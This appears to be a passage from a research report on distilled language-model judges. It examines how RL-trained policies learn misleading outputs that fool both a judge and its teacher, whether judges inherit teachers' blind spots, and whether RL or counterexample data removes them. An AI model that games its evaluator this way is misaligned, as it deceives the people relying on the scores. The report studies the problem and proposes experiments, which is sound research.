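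*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports gains, but its judges guided offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of preferences. The policy had less opportunity to exploit the judge because it couldn't try out new answers and learn which ones fool the judge.

All these runs were much shorter than Liu and colleagues'. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained their policy for only 90 steps with batches of 512, while Liu and colleagues saw the rapid rise only after at least 700 steps with batches of 1,024, or about 15 times as much training. A policy that seems fine after 90 or 250 steps might therefore still learn a misleading strategy later. Short runs can also go wrong, since policies badly fooled Wang's weakest judges within about 20 steps.

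### Whether the teacher passed on the weakness

The misleading outputs fooled both the distilled judge and its teacher, so it's tempting to conclude that the student inherited the weakness.

Imitating the teacher's reasoning seems to have made the distilled judges vulnerable to the same outputs as the teacher. The judges trained by RL without a warm start were trained on the teacher's scores but not its reasoning. Policies trained against them also learned to exploit them, but the teacher gave those policies low scores. The results for reasoning effort also fit this explanation, because policies fooled the teacher most successfully when their judge had imitated the teacher's longest reasoning.

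However, the judges without a warm start might have had the same weakness. If a policy can get the top score from a judge with a simple trick, a harder one earns no extra reward. Imitating the teacher might have made the judge more robust overall by removing its vulnerability to simple tricks, leaving only a weakness that Qwen3 already shared with gpt-oss-120b. The policy would then have taken longer to find that weakness, which would fit the slow progress over the first 700 to 1,000 steps.

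An easy test would be to score the successful policy's outputs with the judges that were trained without a warm start. Low scores would be strong evidence that the distilled judges inherited the weakness. High scores would mean that the weakness didn't depend on the teacher's reasoning, though the judges without a warm start might still have learned it from the teacher's scores. To check for that, the untrained Qwen3 models could score the same outputs.

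The Arena-Hard result is also evidence that the weakness wasn't purely inherited from the teacher. GPT-4.1 wasn't the teacher, used different instructions, and compared pairs of answers instead of scoring single ones, yet it also overrated the outputs. This suggests that many language-model judges share the weakness. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two models may share it because their training was similar. Rerunning the benchmark with Gemini 2.5, which Arena-Hard also supports as a judge, would be a more independent check.

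The tricks that worked on the judges without a warm start didn't work on gpt-oss-120b, so language-model judges don't share all their weaknesses. The most likely explanation is that strong judges share some weaknesses, and that imitating a strong judge's reasoning leaves the student with fewer weaknesses of its own. A policy trained against the student would then be more likely to find a weakness that the teacher shares.

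Raychev and colleagues' results fit a simpler version of this idea. Their reference judge, which outputs only answers, gave the highest ratings to policies trained against other answer-only judges. In both experiments, the evaluator gave higher ratings to policies trained against a judge that had learned to work the same way. A policy's high score may therefore partly reflect the similarity between its training judge and the evaluator.

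### An experiment to separate the two explanations

To tell whether a judge inherited a weakness from its teacher or has one common among judges, researchers would need at least two teachers from different developers. They could train one copy of Qwen3-8B on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and another on DeepSeek-R1's, using only answers that both teachers scored the same, so that only the reasoning would differ. A third copy would learn from the same labels by reinforcement learning, without any teacher's reasoning.

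They would then train the same Llama policy against each judge. *EnGRICH* (2026) is a good template for this step. Its four training conditions use the same requests, starting policy and settings and differ only in the judge, and the final scores come from evaluators not used in training. But its runs last only 100 steps, and the new ones would need to last at least 1,000.

Finally, both teachers, all three judges and several unrelated models would score every policy's outputs. People would also need to check whether each output did what the user asked, because a policy that had actually improved would score well with all the models.

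Suppose the policy trained against gpt-oss-120b's student produces misleading outputs that gpt-oss-120b scores 8.5 out of 9 but DeepSeek-R1 scores only 4, and the reverse holds for the policy trained against DeepSeek-R1's student. Each student would then have passed its teacher's weakness on to its policy. If both teachers and the unrelated models instead gave all the misleading outputs 8.5, the weakness would be common to language-model judges, and changing the teacher wouldn't help.

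Each judge would need several runs, because a policy might learn a strategy in one run but not in another. If each run used as many GPU-hours as Liu and colleagues' longest runs, three runs for each of the three judges would take about 69,000 GPU-hours. Rescoring the outputs that Liu and colleagues already have would take almost no compute by comparison, and could show whether the larger experiment is worth running.

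## Whether reinforcement learning can remove an inherited blind spot

A policy trained against a distilled judge can find the weaknesses that the judge shares with its teacher. Reinforcement learning might remove some of these weaknesses before anyone uses the judge, because the labels it uses can contradict the teacher's judgments. In an appendix to *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues give a valid proof that it should, but RM-R1's own training breaks one of the proof's assumptions and satisfies others only for certain blind spots.

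### The argument from filtered data

Chen and colleagues compare two rules for choosing between two answers. The robust rule, φ<sub>rob</sub>, always picks the better answer. The trivial rule, φ<sub>triv</sub>, is a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, that usually agrees with the robust rule. *D* is the set of answer pairs on which the two rules disagree, meaning the shortcut picks the worse answer. It makes up a share δ of all pairs and a share ε<sub>train</sub> of the pairs in the imitation data.

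Their lemma explains why ε<sub>train</sub> should be the smaller share. Suppose developers keep only the teacher's successful traces. *H* is the part of the data that passes this filter, μ(*H*) is its share of the whole, and *L* is the part that fails. If the filter removes something, and the shortcut fails more often in *L* than in *H*, then

$$\delta - \varepsilon_{\text{train}} = \big(1-\mu(H)\big)\big(\Pr[D \mid L] - \varepsilon_{\text{train}}\big) > 0$$

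Suppose the filter keeps 80 of 100 pairs, and the shortcut fails on 4 of the 80 kept pairs and 6 of the 20 removed pairs. Then ε<sub>train</sub> is 5% and δ is 10%.

The next proposition compares how much each stage gains from giving up the shortcut. For imitation, switching to the robust rule lowers the share of wrong verdicts on the filtered pairs by ε<sub>train</sub>. For reinforcement learning, the switch raises the share of right verdicts on all pairs by δ. In the example, reinforcement learning penalises the shortcut twice as heavily as imitation does.

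The argument is strongest when the teacher follows the shortcut every time. If the shortcut fails on 2% of pairs, a sample of 8,700 pairs would contain about 174 failures, but the teacher would get them all wrong and the filter would remove them. Imitation would then give the student no training signal favoring the robust rule. The 64,000 pairs in the second stage would include about 1,280 failures, and a student that followed the shortcut would lose the reward on each one.

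Imitation may favour the shortcut even more than the proposition implies, because the student can still learn to value length from a trace with the right verdict. In a remark on the proof, Chen and colleagues also describe a version in which the teacher labels the training pairs. If the teacher follows the shortcut, imitation penalises the robust rule whenever it disagrees with the shortcut.

However, the proof isn't specific to reinforcement learning, since supervised training on all the pairs with correct labels would also penalise the shortcut by δ. The practical advantage of reinforcement learning is that it needs only a label for each pair. Supervised training of a reasoning judge also needs a good critique, which the teacher can't write for a pair in its blind spot unless someone tells it the answer.

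### Repaired traces put the failures back

The lemma requires the filter to remove some pairs, but RM-R1 kept every pair and had o3 rewrite Claude's failed traces. μ(*H*) is therefore 1, and the formula makes ε<sub>train</sub> equal to δ. In the example above, all 174 pairs on which the shortcut fails would return to the set, each with a critique by o3 that argues for the labelled answer.

This helps the student, because its warm start already contains evidence against Claude's blind spots. But it also means the lemma can't explain why reinforcement learning improved RM-R1. The shortcut should have failed on about the same share of pairs in both stages, even though the second stage had about seven times as many.

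The lemma fits R1-Reward better, because R1-Reward's second stage concentrates on the pairs that were hard for GPT-4o. But it fits CE-RM worse, because the teacher's verdicts were used to filter the data for both stages.

### How rare the failures would have to be

Chen and colleagues add that a finite set of traces could contain none of the shortcut's failures. For *N* independent traces, the chance of this is (1 − ε<sub>train</sub>)<sup>N</sup>. If the shortcut failed on 1 in 1,000 of the filtered pairs, 8,700 traces would contain about nine failures on average, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 6,000. That chance would rise to one half if the failure rate were about 1 in 12,600.

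At such low rates, reinforcement learning has few failures to learn from. If failures were equally rare in its data, 64,000 pairs would contain about five. Even if the filter had removed nine tenths of the failures from the traces, the full data would contain about 50, or fewer than one per batch of 1,024 pairs. The optimistic argument is therefore strongest for a common blind spot that a filter hides, and weak for a rare one.

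### Where the labels came from

The proposition assumes that every label is correct. Mistakes matter most on the pairs where the shortcut fails, since the two rules agree everywhere else. If the label is right on a share *q* of those pairs, the robust rule's advantage in reward is

$$J(\phi_{\text{rob}}) - J(\phi_{\text{triv}}) = \delta\,(2q-1)$$

If 90% of these labels are right, the advantage falls by a fifth. If half are right, it disappears, and if fewer than half are right, reinforcement learning strengthens the shortcut. A dataset's labels can be very accurate overall but still poor in the blind spot.

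RM-R1's preference data came from several collections. Chen and colleagues took most of them from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which had selected and combined public datasets.

| Source | Pairs | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro, two sets | 31,712 | Scores from ArmoRM, a reward model |
| Math-DPO-10K | 10,000 | Unspecified in *RM-R1* |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | Deliberate errors in one answer, with checks by GPT-4 |
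| Code-Preference-Pairs | 8,000 | Deliberate bugs in one answer |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Human ratings |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | A rule applied to GPT-4's classifications |

People directly rated the answers in only 10% of the pairs. ArmoRM was the only source of 44% of the labels, and GPT-4 contributed to another 21%.

For each Magpie request, a Llama model wrote five answers, and the ones ArmoRM scored highest and lowest became the pair. About half of the Magpie pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues selected were in mathematics, but their labels still came from ArmoRM's scores rather than from checking the final answers.

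ArmoRM may be a weaker judge than the student it helped to train. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it scored 67.7% on RM-Bench and 64.6% on RMB. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 was already seven to nine points ahead on both after its warm start. ArmoRM's labels are probably more accurate than its benchmark scores, because the best and worst of five answers are easier to tell apart than a typical benchmark pair. But when the two models disagree, the student could well be right.

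Liu, Zeng and colleagues also noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter models, and suspected that its ratings were biased. They lowered the scores of whole datasets by up to 0.1 before choosing which pairs to keep. This changed which pairs they kept but not which answer won in each pair, because both answers in a pair came from the same model.

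Liu, Zeng and colleagues list people as the annotators of the safety labels in WildGuardMix, but they used only its training portion, where GPT-4 classified the generated requests and responses (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024, *WildGuard*). People checked a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of its labels for harmful requests and 95% for refusals.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues turned these classifications into preferences by favoring the refusal when the request is harmful and the helpful answer when it is harmless, so misclassifying a request reverses the preference. If GPT-4 was wrong in every disagreement and the 8% disagreement rate applied to all 6,709 pairs, about 540 would have the worse answer marked as better. The true number could be lower, because some disagreements may be human errors and a later filter probably removed some bad labels.

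None of these labels is known to have come from Claude or o3, so they can correct a preference specific to either teacher. They are much less reliable for correcting a preference that most language models share, such as favoring detail. ArmoRM or GPT-4 might have the same preference, and *q* would then be low for the pairs that should have corrected it.

### Pairs that contradict the shortcut

Even perfect labels can't correct a blind spot if no training pair involves it, and filtering can remove the pairs that do. For the safety data, Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already judged correctly, because using all of them had made the model worse at general preferences. So the safety pairs would contain few or no counterexamples to any blind spot that Claude shared with that earlier model.

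*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) used the opposite kind of filter, aiming to collect pairs in which the worse answer looks better. In one method, GPT-4 wrote a request similar to the original but different in meaning, then answered the new request. Its polished but off-topic response is the worse answer, and the better one comes from a weaker model or an existing dataset. This produced 3,062 pairs.

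For the other 5,442 pairs, they asked GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to write an answer with a particular flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part. They then discarded every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge of their own got right. This step and the removal of badly generated answers eliminated about 60% of the original pairs.

Chen and colleagues list the collection under "length bias", but it covers other biases too. Park and colleagues had identified six biases by studying the mistakes of several judges. One is a preference for answers that cite sources or figures. Another appears when a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the text. A good answer asks for the text, but many judges prefer one that summarises an imaginary document.

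Park and colleagues wrote 80 test cases to measure the biases and showed each one in both orders. The table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before training, after supervised training on 268,000 examples of ordinary preference data, and after the same training with OffsetBias added.

| Bias toward | Untrained | Ordinary data | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 23.5 | 76.5 | 85.3 |
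| Specific details and citations | 53.6 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Answers about missing text | 61.5 | 34.6 | 92.3 |
| Continuing the user's text | 79.2 | 83.3 | 95.8 |
| Answering a question inside the text | 41.7 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
| Familiar facts | 58.3 | 75.0 | 83.3 |

Training on ordinary preference data made the judge much better at not being swayed by length, but apparently worse on missing text and on questions inside the text. Adding about 3% more examples, chosen to mislead judges, reversed both declines. Each row covers only 12 to 17 distinct cases, so small changes are weak evidence. But accuracy on missing text rose from 9 to 24 of 26 trials (34.6% to 92.3%), which is hard to attribute to chance.

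These results support the idea that labels can remove a blind spot when the data contain enough counterexamples. They also show that supervised training can remove one without reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues didn't test whether the judge had inherited its biases from a teacher, and an inherited bias might be harder or easier to remove.

The correction doesn't always carry over to other kinds of tests. When Park and colleagues left out the off-topic pairs, accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, but accuracy on two other benchmarks barely changed. The wrong answers in one of LLMBar's sets are constructed in almost the same way as those in the off-topic pairs. The pairs with deliberate flaws raised accuracy by three to five points on all three benchmarks.

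Counterexamples can also overcorrect a judge's bias. When Park and colleagues used the pairs to retrain a scalar reward model, its accuracy on length bias rose from 41.2% to 82.4%, but its accuracy on familiar facts fell from 91.7% to 58.3%. They warn that a set of counterexamples introduces the opposite bias, and recommend using it only alongside other data.

The OffsetBias pairs in RM-R1's data protect well against errors in GPT-4's style. They protect less well against errors in Claude's style, because Claude wrote the flawed answer in only 1,044 of them, and the version used was Claude 3 Opus, which is older than the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The known sources of RM-R1's data contain little that would directly counter a preference for that newer model's style.

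### When newer models write the answers

A preference dataset also becomes outdated as new models appear. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on answers from models newer than those in the judges' training data. The older group of models solved about 25% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer group solved about 45%. Judges compared pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, by the same model, so they couldn't choose by recognising a model's style.

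GPT-4o wrote critiques of these pairs, and three student models learned from the critiques through supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both. A verdict counted as right only if the judge chose the correct solution in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Judges trained on the older group's solutions scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer group's solutions.

Part of that drop is unrelated to training, because the newer solutions seem harder to judge. The untrained 8-billion-parameter models also scored 3.0 and 4.7 points lower on them. The gain from training on newer solutions is a better measure of how much the old data had aged. When tested on newer solutions, judges trained on newer solutions beat those trained on older ones by the following margins.

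| Training | Llama, 8B | Ministral, 8B | Mistral, 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 7.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Both | 4.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |

Training the judges to imitate GPT-4o's correct critiques of newer solutions raised their scores by at most two points. DPO, which also used its wrong critiques, raised them by four to eight. Both methods used the same pairs, so the difference comes from what each could learn from them. This mildly supports the optimistic argument, because reinforcement learning also penalises critiques that end in a wrong verdict. But unlike DPO, reinforcement learning works from the student's mistakes rather than the teacher's.

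Singh and colleagues kept a pair only if GPT-4o had judged it correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once, which excluded any pair it always misjudged. Their results therefore show that a judge needs fresh examples, but they don't show whether those examples could correct GPT-4o's blind spots.

A judge may also learn a correction for particular questions but not for similar ones. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were less accurate on new questions than on new answers to their training questions, by up to 10.2 points. If the same holds for reinforcement learning, a judge could stop using a shortcut on its training questions but still use it on others.

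Developers don't have to retrain a judge from scratch each time new models appear. Singh and colleagues took judges trained by DPO on the older solutions and trained them on the newer ones for about 1,000 more steps. This closed the gap with a fully retrained judge for Ministral, narrowed it to less than a point for Mistral, and halved it for Llama.

### How often the student finds the right verdict

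Under GRPO, the judge learns nothing from a pair if all seven verdicts are wrong. Whether it can learn from a pair in a blind spot therefore depends on the probability that the warm-started judge reaches the right verdict by chance. If that probability is *p*, at least one of *G* critiques is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>G</sup>.

| Chance of a right verdict | Groups of 7 with a success | Groups of 32 with a success |
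|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 81% |
| 1% | 7% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

In the earlier example, 1,280 pairs of the second-stage data were in the blind spot. With seven samples per pair and a 5% chance of success for each sample, about 390 of those pairs would give the judge something to learn from in one pass. With a 1% chance it would be about 90, and with a 0.1% chance about 9. A few early successes can lead to more, because each one makes similar critiques more likely on the next pair. If the blind spot is very strong, this process may never start.

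Accuracy is an average over many pairs, so it doesn't show this probability for any single pair. The student trained on GPT-4's evaluations scored 18.2% on pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the worse answer. If it had an 18% chance of being right on every pair, about three quarters of its groups of seven critiques would contain at least one correct judgment. If it was always right on 18% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, no group would contain both correct and incorrect judgments, so GRPO would teach it nothing from these pairs. Developers could distinguish these cases by sampling 100 critiques per pair before reinforcement learning.

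If the probability of sampling a correct verdict is too low, more samples help, though 32 critiques take more than four times as much compute as seven. Training on o3's repaired traces is probably a better remedy, because they show the student critiques that reach the right verdict on pairs where Claude failed. This should make such critiques more likely when sampling begins. Using these traces breaks the lemma's assumption, but it may make RM-R1's blind spots easier to correct.

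### A new shortcut in place of the old one

Correct verdicts often come with flawed critiques, so a judge can also stop making an error without learning why it was wrong. The proposition can't represent this because it treats a judge as a rule that turns a pair of answers into a verdict. Two judges that always choose the same answer are therefore identical in the proof, even if one checks facts and the other counts bullet points.

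OffsetBias could teach a judge a new shortcut. GPT-4 wrote the worse answer in 7,460 of the 8,504 pairs, so a judge that recognised GPT-4's style and always rejected it would get about 88% of the pairs right without looking for errors. Park and colleagues say the improvement could have come from learning to notice errors or from learning to reject GPT-4's characteristic qualities.

The rest of the Skywork data may not discourage that habit. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list GPT-4 as a source of answers only for OffsetBias, where it nearly always wrote the losing one. The other datasets they list contain answers by people and by models such as Llama and Mixtral. A judge that had inherited a preference for GPT-4's prose could therefore learn the opposite preference and still get almost the full reward. It would then underrate GPT-4's good answers, but its blind spot would seem completely removed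 on a test made only of GPT-4's bad answers.

### The best rule and the one that training reaches

All of these conditions concern the reward, but a correct reward doesn't guarantee that training will find the robust rule. The proposition shows that the robust rule earns the highest possible reward and that any rule earning the same reward must give the same verdicts on essentially all pairs. It doesn't show whether training would lead the judge to the robust rule, or how long that would take.

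A judge could stop at a mixture of shortcuts that earns nearly as much reward as the robust rule, especially if any small change to the mixture lowers the reward. It might also be unable to follow the robust rule. In the sickle-cell case, the warm-started judge wrongly denied that vision loss was a symptom. A reward can encourage a judge to check the facts, but a judge that doesn't know the disease can damage the retina will not learn this by comparing answers. The proposition is better evidence about blind spots caused by misplaced priorities than about those caused by missing knowledge.

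### Measuring one bias through both stages

None of the experiments discussed so far measures a specific bias in the same judge before distillation, after the warm start, and after reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues report RM-R1's overall accuracy after each stage, but accuracy can rise while a particular bias stays the same. Liu, Li and colleagues measured the preference for GPT-4's answers before and after supervised training, but their experiment ended there.

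Researchers could start by giving the students taught by GPT-4 and by Qwen the same reinforcement learning and checking whether the gap of about 18 points between them on OffsetBias closes. If both ended at 60%, reinforcement learning would have removed the inherited part of the bias. If they ended at 45% and 62%, it would have improved both judges but left the inherited difference almost unchanged. The second student is essential because the first one's improvement from 18% to 45% would look like a success by itself.

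The preference data should come in two versions, one with several thousand counterexamples to the bias and one with none, to test whether general practice in judging is enough to remove the bias. Another pair of students could learn from the same counterexamples by supervised fine-tuning on their own correct critiques. If they improved as much as the students trained with reinforcement learning, the labels would explain the improvement, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

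The test needs some pairs in which GPT-4's answer is worse and others in which it is better, so that a judge can't succeed by always rejecting GPT-4. People should write or check the labels, and the flaws should come from a different method than the flaws in the training data. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the standard error of a score would be at most 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect whether an 18-point gap closes. Several runs of each condition would show how much the results depend on random sampling.

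The same experiment could test the sampling calculation. Before reinforcement learning, researchers would draw 100 critiques from each student for every training pair in the blind spot and record how many were correct. If the calculation describes the main obstacle, the students should improve first on pairs with several correct critiques, and should improve on pairs with none only if what they learn from the other pairs generalizes.
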